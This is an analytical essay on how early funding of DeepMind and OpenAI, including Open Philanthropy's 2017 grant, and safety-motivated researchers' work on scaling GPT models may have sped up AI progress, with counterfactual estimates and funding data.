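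After the sale, Google put far more money into DeepMind than all the earlier investors combined. Within a few years DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff alone, about ten times what the third round had raised. Google paid for nearly all the work that made DeepMind famous, though the early investors had paid for the team and its first important result.

### If DeepMind had started two years late

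If Hassabis had found his first investor at the end of 2012, after AlexNet, raising money would have been easier but hiring would have been harder. He told a London audience that he had expected to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", with talent that American companies were overlooking (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). A company starting two years later would have lost much of that advantage and would have competed with Google and Baidu for hires from the start.

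The Atari work of December 2013 would have been the first result to suffer. DeepMind combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring. Successive frames of a game look almost alike, and training a network on them in order tends to make learning unstable, so the program stored its past experience and trained on random samples from it. Using the same design for all seven games tested, it beat earlier programs on six and a human expert on three.

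DeepMind produced its Atari-playing system three years after Thiel's investment. At the same pace, a company that started two years later would have produced it at the end of 2015, but it seems fairly likely that someone else would have done so first. Researchers had known the underlying learning rule, Q-learning, since 1989, and AlexNet had shown what deep networks could do. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work, had studied in Alberta, a centre of reinforcement learning, and Toronto, a centre of deep learning. The field would probably have lost less than two years, though few other groups were trying to combine the two methods.

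Before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, most researchers thought such a win was ten years away. That forecast overstates how long the win would have been delayed without DeepMind, because researchers had overestimated how hard the problem was for anyone. Other groups had access to the same neural networks and search methods, and would have found out that they worked in less than ten years. David Silver, who led the project, had helped write master-level programs for Go on a small board before he joined DeepMind. Other groups lacked the combination of Google's computing power and a leader who had wanted since the 1990s to beat the best human Go player.

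AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended more on DeepMind itself. Mallaby says that after two years the team had the best system in the world, and its leader thought they couldn't get much further. Hassabis disagreed and put someone else in charge. By 2020 the system was accurate enough to be useful to biologists, and the work later won a Nobel Prize. The academic teams it had beaten would presumably have kept improving, but nobody can say how soon they would have matched its accuracy. AlphaFold also doesn't obviously bring AGI nearer, so even people who want AGI to come later would have reason to regret a delay to AlphaFold.

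### The effect on language models

DeepMind's direct contribution to early language models was small. Hassabis says that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind together made about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. His examples include AlphaGo, which came from DeepMind, and the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, which other Google researchers introduced in 2017. *Book review* notes that DeepMind was slow to see how much language models would improve with scale and fell behind around 2019. If DeepMind had never existed, some of its researchers might have gone to Google Brain and worked on language models sooner.

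DeepMind had a larger indirect effect, through OpenAI. Musk tried to buy DeepMind but lost it to Google. Mallaby describes OpenAI as the first rival that Musk and Altman set up in response, and Hagey says Thiel and Altman's conversations about DeepMind's progress helped inspire it. Without DeepMind, Musk would have had less reason to start a competitor in 2015, though he would still have quarrelled with Page about whether AI might destroy humanity, and Page would still have had Google Brain.

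If DeepMind had started two years later, OpenAI might have started later too, because Google could not have bought DeepMind in January 2014 and Musk would not have resented losing his bid for it.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much DeepMind's early money alone sped up AI. The part that ran through OpenAI is at least easy to break down. Let *p* be the chance that DeepMind would have failed without that money, *q* the chance that OpenAI would then never have started, and *t* the time by which OpenAI brought language models forward. The expected speed-up is

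*p* × *q* × *t*.

If *p* and *q* are both one half and *t* is a year, the early money gets credit for three months. If both chances are one in five, it gets about two weeks. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on two chances that nobody can measure. OpenAI's donors can also claim some of the same time, because OpenAI may have needed both DeepMind's example and their money.

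## The $30 million grant to OpenAI, 2017

When Open Philanthropy recommended its grant in March 2017, OpenAI was fifteen months old and already had researchers, an office and several rich backers. The grant came too late to determine whether OpenAI would exist, as Thiel's investment may have done for DeepMind. At most, it changed how much OpenAI could do before Microsoft began funding it, who had a say in running it, and who wanted to work there.

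### OpenAI's first donors

Much of what is public about OpenAI's early funding came out through Musk's lawsuit. A January 2026 court ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 because they thought "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the trial settled little about who had promised what to whom.

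Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI therefore announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

Far less than $1 billion arrived. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, but the public copy blacks out the breakdown that follows. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* add up to the same total:

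| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |

The nonprofit's expenses seem to collapse in 2019 because OpenAI moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new for-profit company that year. So what the donors had paid for became part of the business that Microsoft invested in.

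Musk gave $38 million, about 29 percent of total donations, and Open Philanthropy gave about 23 percent. The other donors gave roughly $65 million. Musk's contribution included $12.7 million for office rent, and most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and he planned to visit about once a week.

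Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations with top researchers that were advancing the state of the art and trying to build very powerful AI. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks.

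The motive of gaining influence matters for judging the decision, but it doesn't determine the grant's effect on AI progress, because OpenAI could spend the money on the same researchers and computers as any other funding. Open Philanthropy also expected that general support for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership. In its published reasoning, it didn't discuss whether the grant might bring dangerous AI closer, though it did say that OpenAI had significant other sources of money.

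When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### How far the money went

OpenAI's costs were rising so fast that $30 million did not last long. The whole grant would have covered twelve and a half months of spending at the 2017 rate of about $2.4 million a month, but only seven at the 2018 rate of $4.3 million. If OpenAI received equal instalments in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and costs in 2019 were no lower than in 2018, the first instalment covered a little over four months and the other two at most a little over two months each, for a total of no more than nine months.

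OpenAI also had very little in reserve. At the end of 2017, its net assets were smaller than the first instalment. Without the first two instalments, and with everything else unchanged, its net assets would have been negative $17.8 million by the end of 2018, a deficit equal to about four months of spending at that year's rate. So without the grant, from around the end of 2017 OpenAI would have had to raise more money elsewhere, borrow, or spend less.

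In September 2017, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. OpenAI says that he withheld money during talks about a for-profit company in which he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. If OpenAI had had $10 million less, its other founders would have been in a weaker position to refuse Musk. Hoffman might have paid more, or OpenAI might have ended up inside Tesla, as Musk later proposed. A fairly small grant could therefore have had a large effect, but it is hard to say whether an OpenAI run by Musk would have moved faster or slower.

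### Moskovitz's answer to the critics

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about what would have happened without it. He thinks there is practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start, which is hard to dispute because it started before the grant. He also makes the more debatable claim that the money made almost no difference to the pace of AI. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on funds sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and raised money before 2019. Another possibility is that its first donors would have given more.

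Both have some merit. Contributions rose by half in 2018, although Musk left the board that February and afterwards paid only rent. Subtracting the rent and an instalment of the grant leaves about $36 million that must have come from other donors that year. Contributions rose despite doubts about OpenAI's prospects. Altman testified that people asked what Musk's departure would mean for its funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

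Microsoft had been interested from the start. Nadella sent OpenAI's launch announcement to his executives the day after it appeared, and in 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing power in return for being named as a sponsor. By March 2018, Altman was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and by August he had a draft of the terms for the for-profit company.

If going without the grant had left OpenAI short by four months' spending, and this had made everything happen four months earlier, OpenAI would have announced its capped-profit company around November 2018 and signed with Microsoft around March 2019. Microsoft's first $1 billion was more than thirty times the grant. Getting it four months early could well have sped up the research more than losing the grant slowed it down. If so, the grant delayed AI slightly. Moskovitz says he hopes Open Philanthropy's participation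 did slow things down, though he argues more firmly that it didn't speed them up.

One critic doubted that OpenAI could have replaced the money so easily. Giving an outsider a board seat seems a large concession, the critic argued, and OpenAI would have had little reason to make it if other funders would have asked for less. Moskovitz replied that a board seat is a normal thing to offer a major early backer and does little harm unless the relationship turns hostile. As he remembers it, Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. This answers the point about the seat, but Altman's relaxed manner is weak evidence about how much he needed the money. Fundraisers have reason to look as if they could do without it, and the accounts show that OpenAI was spending money nearly as fast as it came in.

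### Research as a lottery

Another critic objected that Moskovitz assumes OpenAI would have had something to sell if it had gone to investors early. A lab can't know in advance which experiments will work. If an expensive one fails, its researchers must either drop the idea or try a slightly different version, and that choice may depend on how much money is left. With less money, OpenAI might have given up too soon and had nothing impressive to show Microsoft.

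The critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, meaning an extremely impressive model. If the chance of winning on each draw is *p*, a lab that makes *n* draws wins at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If OpenAI could already afford *m* draws, the thirty paid for by the grant raise its chance of winning by

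(1 − *p*)^*m* − (1 − *p*)^(*m* + 30).

How much this comes to depends mainly on how much other money OpenAI had:

| Other money | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 26.0 percent | 26.0 |
| $100 million | 63.4 percent | 72.9 percent | 9.5 |
| $1 billion | 99.996 percent | 99.997 percent | 0.001 |

Moskovitz's argument fits the last row. He pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on. But only 13 percent of that sum had arrived by the end of 2020, and Musk, who had offered to make up any shortfall, was withholding money within two years of the launch. OpenAI's other donors gave about $103 million from 2016 to 2020, so the middle row is closer to what happened.

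The 1 percent was only an illustration, but it is nearly the value of *p* at which the grant makes the most difference. In the critic's model, with $100 million of other money, the thirty extra draws raise OpenAI's chance of a breakthrough by at most 9.6 percentage points, when *p* is about 0.9 percent. At 5 percent a draw, they add less than half a point, because OpenAI would probably have won anyway. At 0.1 percent, they add 2.7 points, because thirty more tries rarely produce a win.

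Converting this into time requires a guess at how much a breakthrough at OpenAI would have sped up AI. If it brought AI forward by a year, a 9.5-percentage-point higher chance of one amounts to about five weeks on average. If other donors would have replaced four-fifths of the grant, OpenAI would have had 124 draws without it and 130 with it. The six extra draws add 1.7 percentage points, or about six days.

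DeepMind came to spend $260 million a year on staff alone, and a lab spending at that rate goes through $30 million in six weeks. If OpenAI and DeepMind were choosing experiments from the same pool of ideas, the grant could not have brought the first breakthrough forward by more than six weeks. This limit doesn't hold if OpenAI was trying things that nobody else would have tried, which is the usual argument for giving its researchers more credit than its donors.

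Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company that did only research for most of its existence, and had watched it raise money several times. Investors funded it without waiting for a spectacular result, because someone got excited about the story and the company reached smaller goals along the way. When Vicarious later earned a little revenue from robotics, investors valued it less. He also noted that OpenAI would have needed to replace $30 million, not raise $1 billion on the strength of its work so far.

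Suppose each draw from the urn also has a 5 percent chance of a modest success, enough to raise another $30 million. A lab with $100 million then has less than a 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing to show investors. With only its first $30 million, it has a 79 percent chance of at least one such success. On these numbers, OpenAI would usually have survived without the grant, although it might have lost some months looking for new backers.

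Moskovitz seems right that the founders' reputation would have drawn enough investment to keep OpenAI alive. But OpenAI could have survived without staying at the frontier, and one company's experience doesn't show that reaching milestones would have brought in enough money at the right time. Moskovitz also has a reason to prefer the conclusion that the grant made little difference, since he paid for it and fears the technology it may have advanced.

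### The grant as an endorsement

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (July 2023), Remmelt asked what would have happened if safety-minded funders had not backed the labs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the $30 million had sped up AI far less than the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI had. Open Philanthropy's support had implied that OpenAI was a good place for them to work, and he thought they had sped up AI by something like six months to three years.

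Even so, he said the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. The board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI, and he believed this had led the company to put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control. He also thought having effective altruists at OpenAI was probably good overall, because of their safety work and the influence they gained, though he didn't think their work on making models more capable was good in itself.

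Nick Laing, another participant, objected that the grant could be harmful even if it contributed only 0.001 percent to the race between AI companies. Greenblatt replied that a race 0.001 percent faster would be a very good trade for an OpenAI 5 percent more focused on safety, although he thought the real speed-up was far above 0.001 percent. If AGI was ten years away, a 0.001 percent speed-up would bring it about 53 minutes closer. Laing then guessed that a 0.1 percent speed-up, nearly four days on the same assumption, might do more harm than the added focus on safety did good, but said a decent argument could change his mind.

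The direct effect of the money looks tiny by this standard. By the rule of thumb for single payments, $30 million brings AGI forward by less than three hours if the field is spending $100 billion a year when AGI arrives. If the endorsement caused just 1 percent of the speed-up that Greenblatt attributes to staff, it brought AGI forward by between two and eleven days.

It is unclear how much of the staff's effect was due to the grant. Greenblatt himself said that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without it. Two of the most important, Amodei and Christiano, were there before Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The movement also steered people towards the labs in other ways, such as the job recommendations of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which Remmelt lists alongside the grants. The endorsement could have mattered more than the money even if it persuaded only a few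 people to join, but nobody seems to have asked OpenAI's early employees whether the grant affected their decision.

Howell doubted that grants worked as a seal of approval for energy start-ups, which is a reason for some caution here. But job-seekers who already trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement may have taken its approval more seriously than venture capitalists took the Department of Energy's.

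### The board seat in hindsight

Karnofsky gave his view in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (2023), about a month after ChatGPT came out. In the passage that a reader copied into Remmelt's discussion, he agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, other things being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and called the question "highly debatable". He said OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have done similar work in its place. He also defended the grant separately from OpenAI's record, saying that much of its purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions.

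His comparison of OpenAI with an imagined replacement company is also a replacement argument, so it depends on when that company would have appeared. If it would have appeared at about the same time, OpenAI changed who led the field more than it changed when advances happened, and the grant, at 23 percent of the donations OpenAI received, changed the timing even less. If it would have appeared years later, his comparison leaves out the main harm, which is that OpenAI made those advances happen sooner.

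Tax filings list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. He left because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman, but he returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, a director with ties to effective altruism, then left the board. According to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, Toner said the firing was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

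The grant's critics took this as proof that Open Philanthropy had bought very little, since the directors who shared its worries lost their power when they finally used it. Some added that the grant had given OpenAI an undeserved reputation for caution, and that $30 million could have paid for years of work at an organisation devoted to safety alone. One argued that the decision was so obviously bad, even given what people knew in 2017, that everyone involved should lose credibility.

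Defenders answered that Altman's return was far from certain. Betting markets had given him a real chance of not returning, and if he had stayed out, the same critics would probably be calling the board seat a success. Moskovitz had already said that a single director's influence is hard to establish, and that Karnofsky's was mostly in getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance.

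Promises made under that kind of influence can also come to mean less over time. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to the control of superintelligent AI, and one participant in Remmelt's discussion took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, spread over four years, and that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be about 300 times larger after four years, and the promised share would be a very small part of what OpenAI was using.

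Others thought the grant was defensible and that the mistake came later, when people worried about AI risk failed to keep the several seats they held on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky still tries to influence AI companies from the inside. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, introduces him as having joined Anthropic and explains his view that a frontier lab can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for its competitors to copy.

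## Safety-motivated researchers and the scaling of GPT, 2018 to 2020

Greenblatt's July 2023 guess of a speed-up of six months to three years covered everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist or longtermist motives. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and so to avoiding extinction.) He didn't explain how he reached the guess, and said he tended to think the speed-up was bigger than other people he talked to did.

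If the field's input doubles every year, the formula for a permanent rise in input implies that a gain of six months means these people raised the total by 41 percent, and a gain of three years means they multiplied it by eight. A few dozen employees can't do that through their own hours of work, but they could have done it by changing what the whole field spent its money on, most likely through the GPT language models.

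### What the models and the scaling laws showed

A GPT model is a transformer that learns to predict the next word of a text. Alec Radford built the first one at OpenAI in 2018. It had about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 functionally similar. Participants found it remarkable that simply enlarging the model and its training data had produced new abilities.

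Before GPT-3, a language system usually needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 no extra training for individual tasks. They put an instruction, and sometimes a few worked examples, into the text the model had to continue. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85 with some, compared with 55 for GPT-2. On the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, it got 64.3 percent right without examples and 71.2 percent with them, matching or beating systems that had trained for the quiz and also answered from memory. It still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

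Four months earlier, OpenAI had published a reason to expect something like this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model predicts text better. When data and computing power are plentiful, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters follows

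*L* = (*c*/*N*)^0.076,

where *c* is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent. The loss falls in the same regular way with more data and with more computation, and ten times the computation, well spent, cuts it by about 11 percent. The shape of the network hardly matters. A company could thus run cheap experiments on small models and predict the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. It could not predict which abilities would come with the lower loss, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

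### Who did the work

Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked part-time at OpenAI, led the scaling-laws study with Sam McCandlish. Dario Amodei guided it, and Tom Brown was one of four people who wrote the fast transformer code. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Brown, four of the study's ten authors, later helped found Anthropic. Five of Anthropic's seven founders are among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, and Brown is listed first.

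They left to start a company that promised to put safety first, which is some evidence that they cared about safety, though some of them may have started worrying about it late. There is earlier evidence for Amodei, who oversaw safety research at OpenAI, where one of his teams began training AI systems on human feedback in 2017. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. GPT-1 was too weak for that, so he and Radford worked together to build a bigger one.

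Radford made no public commitment to safety, and he had started the GPT line without Amodei's group. Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed the scaling work, is harder to classify. He later founded Safe Superintelligence, but at the time he mainly wanted to test his belief that larger transformers would be much more capable.

Amodei probably made the most difference in 2019, when OpenAI had to decide how big GPT-3 should be. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single model. At the time, researchers considered a training run on a few dozen chips large. According to Hao, many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, which would lengthen its lead over less careful rivals.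 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him for their own reasons.

A prediction was worth having because GPT-3 was expensive. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, estimates that the final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing for the project, including experiments, cost $49 million. The $49 million is almost as much as OpenAI's nonprofit spent in total in 2018.

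If the safety-motivated researchers had refused to take part, Radford, Sutskever and Altman would still have wanted a larger GPT. They might have taken a smaller step, or waited for more evidence before spending so much. A delay of several months to a year or two seems plausible, but people outside the company can do little more than guess. The delay to the field would have been no longer than OpenAI's lead over the next lab, which outsiders can roughly check.

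### What others already knew

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that performance improves predictably with scale. The researchers, at Baidu, trained networks on increasingly large datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, errors fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that OpenAI later found. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. The earlier hints cited in the paper include a speech-recognition study on which Amodei was the lead author while he was at Baidu.

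*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* was a closer precedent. Released in September 2019, it predicts a network's error from the sizes of the model and its dataset together. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that its formula resembles theirs and say that it appeared after they had finished their own work. So two groups found much the same relationship within months of each other, and it would have become known without OpenAI.

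Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any increase in computing power to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more data, which is close to how OpenAI built GPT-3.

Still, knowing the scaling law did not make companies act on it. Baidu had its own scaling results in 2017 but did not announce a language model of GPT-3's size, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, until December 2021. The four-year gap suggests that willingness to bet tens of millions of dollars on the trend continuing was scarcer than knowledge of the trend. That supports giving more credit to whoever made the bet at OpenAI than to whoever first found the trend.

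### How long the others took

The replication lag is the most direct check on Greenblatt's range. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and these are the main models that followed (several of the training dates are estimates):

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Public announcement | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | Around the end of 2020 | April 2021 | Probably weaker |
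| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Unclear |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| PaLM | Google | Late 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, and a deliberate copy |

The shortest clear lag is Gopher's, at seven months after GPT-3's publication. But OpenAI held GPT-3 back before publishing it. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019, and counting from then would make the lag fourteen months.

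A lag like this can understate OpenAI's effect, because its rivals had seen that the method worked. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in October 2019 and, according to Hao, brought and circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling language models. DeepMind began scaling up soon after he arrived. Irving later said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", and Gopher's developers called OpenAI's work their inspiration. If OpenAI had never scaled its models, DeepMind would have had neither the memo nor the example. As Rethink Priorities reports, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and improve so predictably.

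The lag can also overstate the effect if rivals were already close. Google's largest transformer had about 300 million parameters in October 2018. Nvidia reached 8 billion in 2019, Google 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft 17 billion in February 2020. The largest model outside OpenAI therefore grew 57-fold in sixteen months. At that pace, it would have reached GPT-3's size in about November 2020, six months after GPT-3 appeared. But Nvidia had based its model closely on GPT-2, so this trend was not independent of OpenAI either. A model with more parameters is also not always more capable.

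Once GPT-3 existed, a company about to train a similar model had less reason to go ahead, and might wait and build something better. Google's PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3, so part of PaLM's lag behind GPT-3 reflects Google's aim of doing more than catching up, although Google's leaders also showed little interest in scaling language models before ChatGPT.

Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had done the work behind the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers but not published it, another group would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 within six months, with a 90 percent range of one to eighteen months. If OpenAI had not done the work at all, this would probably have taken longer, since people who move between labs carry ideas with them, even unpublished ones.

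Cottier also asked how early GPT-3 was compared with what experts could have expected just before it came out. He combined three answers:

- The average trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, 25 months later. He gave this 30 percent of the weight.
- Leading models often use about ten times as much computation as the trend line predicts. Allowing for that gives July 2020, only two months later. He gave this half of the weight.
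- A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20 percent.

The weighted average is eleven months, with a range of five to seventeen. This result depends heavily on the weights, since the method Cottier trusted most alone gives two months. The result does at least suggest that GPT-3 came more than a few weeks early.

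Suppose OpenAI was eleven months ahead of other labs. If OpenAI had taken six months longer without the safety-motivated researchers, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived six months later. If it had taken two years longer, the delay would have been only eleven months, because another lab would have built such a model first. The low end of Greenblatt's range fits these numbers fairly well. An estimate of three years does not fit unless later work at OpenAI added a great deal, or the other labs would have taken much longer without OpenAI's example.

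### Ellen's case against the researchers

Remmelt Ellen, who started the 2023 discussion of the grant, argued in 2025 for an effect near the top of that range. He guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the bottlenecks. In his view, its members acted as "moderate accelerationists" whatever they believed about the risks.

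In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2. Hao describes him as the last holdout at Microsoft over investing in OpenAI, and the demonstration persuaded him just enough. Ellen argues that without it, Microsoft might not have invested its first $1 billion, which OpenAI needed to pay for the computing power behind GPT-3. It is plausible that a few people's work had a disproportionate effect in this way. But Radford had as much to do with GPT-2 as Amodei did, and Microsoft's chief executive already wanted to improve the company's position in AI.

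Ellen then argues that nobody else would have done the same. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, urged his division to combine its computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders did not follow his plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down their own researchers' requests for similar resources. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a project without a clear idea of its use.

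Google's reluctance is good evidence against a simple replacement argument. But Ellen goes too far when he says that no other company was prepared to train transformers on text at this scale. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had each built models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out. DeepMind, AI21 Labs and Naver may have needed GPT-3's example, but all three trained models of about its size or larger before ChatGPT.

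Ellen also blames the researchers for publishing. The scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper showed competitors what to do, and he finds this reckless for people who wanted more time to work on safety. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up similar models, which supports him. But interest rose most after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020 and they began posting what it could do. Amodei had argued against a quick release, and Ellen himself reports that Amodei apparently felt misled by Altman. So people outside the safety-motivated group are responsible for some of this race effect, in which rivals speed up in response to a competitor.

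Ellen says he is presenting one side, and he concedes that Sutskever, Radford and others shared the work. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee did not go into detail, so the reply does little to settle how far GPT-3 moved the field.

Another critic agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI without any direct safety benefit, but thought releasing it early was better than waiting. The critic argued that if nobody had scaled up language models until later, cheaper chips would have made progress more abrupt, leaving less time to study each generation of models. Researchers call this buildup of unused computing capacity a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI in those years, has written that in hindsight the effect seems real. He guessed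 that it outweighed all the good that extra safety work would have done if AI had moved more slowly.

An overhang also reduces the speed-up, because labs that start late catch up quickly. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run for its copy of GPT-3 cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, largely because newer chips were more efficient. A lab starting in 2022 with the $12 million OpenAI spent could have bought roughly seven times the computation used for GPT-3. Delaying GPT-3 by a year would therefore probably have delayed AGI by less than a year.

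Ellen answers that the chips did not improve independently of the boom in language models. The boom led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in design and production, so a later boom would have started with less hardware available. This is right for the years after ChatGPT, but it applies less to the chips that Meta used, because Nvidia released them in the same month that the GPT-3 paper came out.

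### How much depended on a few people

Another way to divide the credit is to trace where AI's efficiency gains came from. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen found in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the new methods behind large language models. OpenAI was an important source of ideas but far from the only one.

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which methods had mattered in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than half, and all of them together had reduced it by less than a factor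 of ten.

Two larger changes produced most of the remaining gains, and neither came from OpenAI's safety-motivated researchers. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

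The transformer's advantage also grows with computation. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth of an LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to a 77-fold advantage at 2017 scale and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 scale. They conclude that growing computing budgets, more than a steady flow of discoveries, may explain most of what looks like progress in algorithms.

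If these findings are right, any company that paid for large enough training runs would have got most of these gains, with or without Amodei's group. That supports the replacement argument in the long run. It also means that deciding to spend much more, much sooner, as happened with GPT-3, both bought extra computation and made each unit of it more productive. However, the experiments only covered models with up to 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations.

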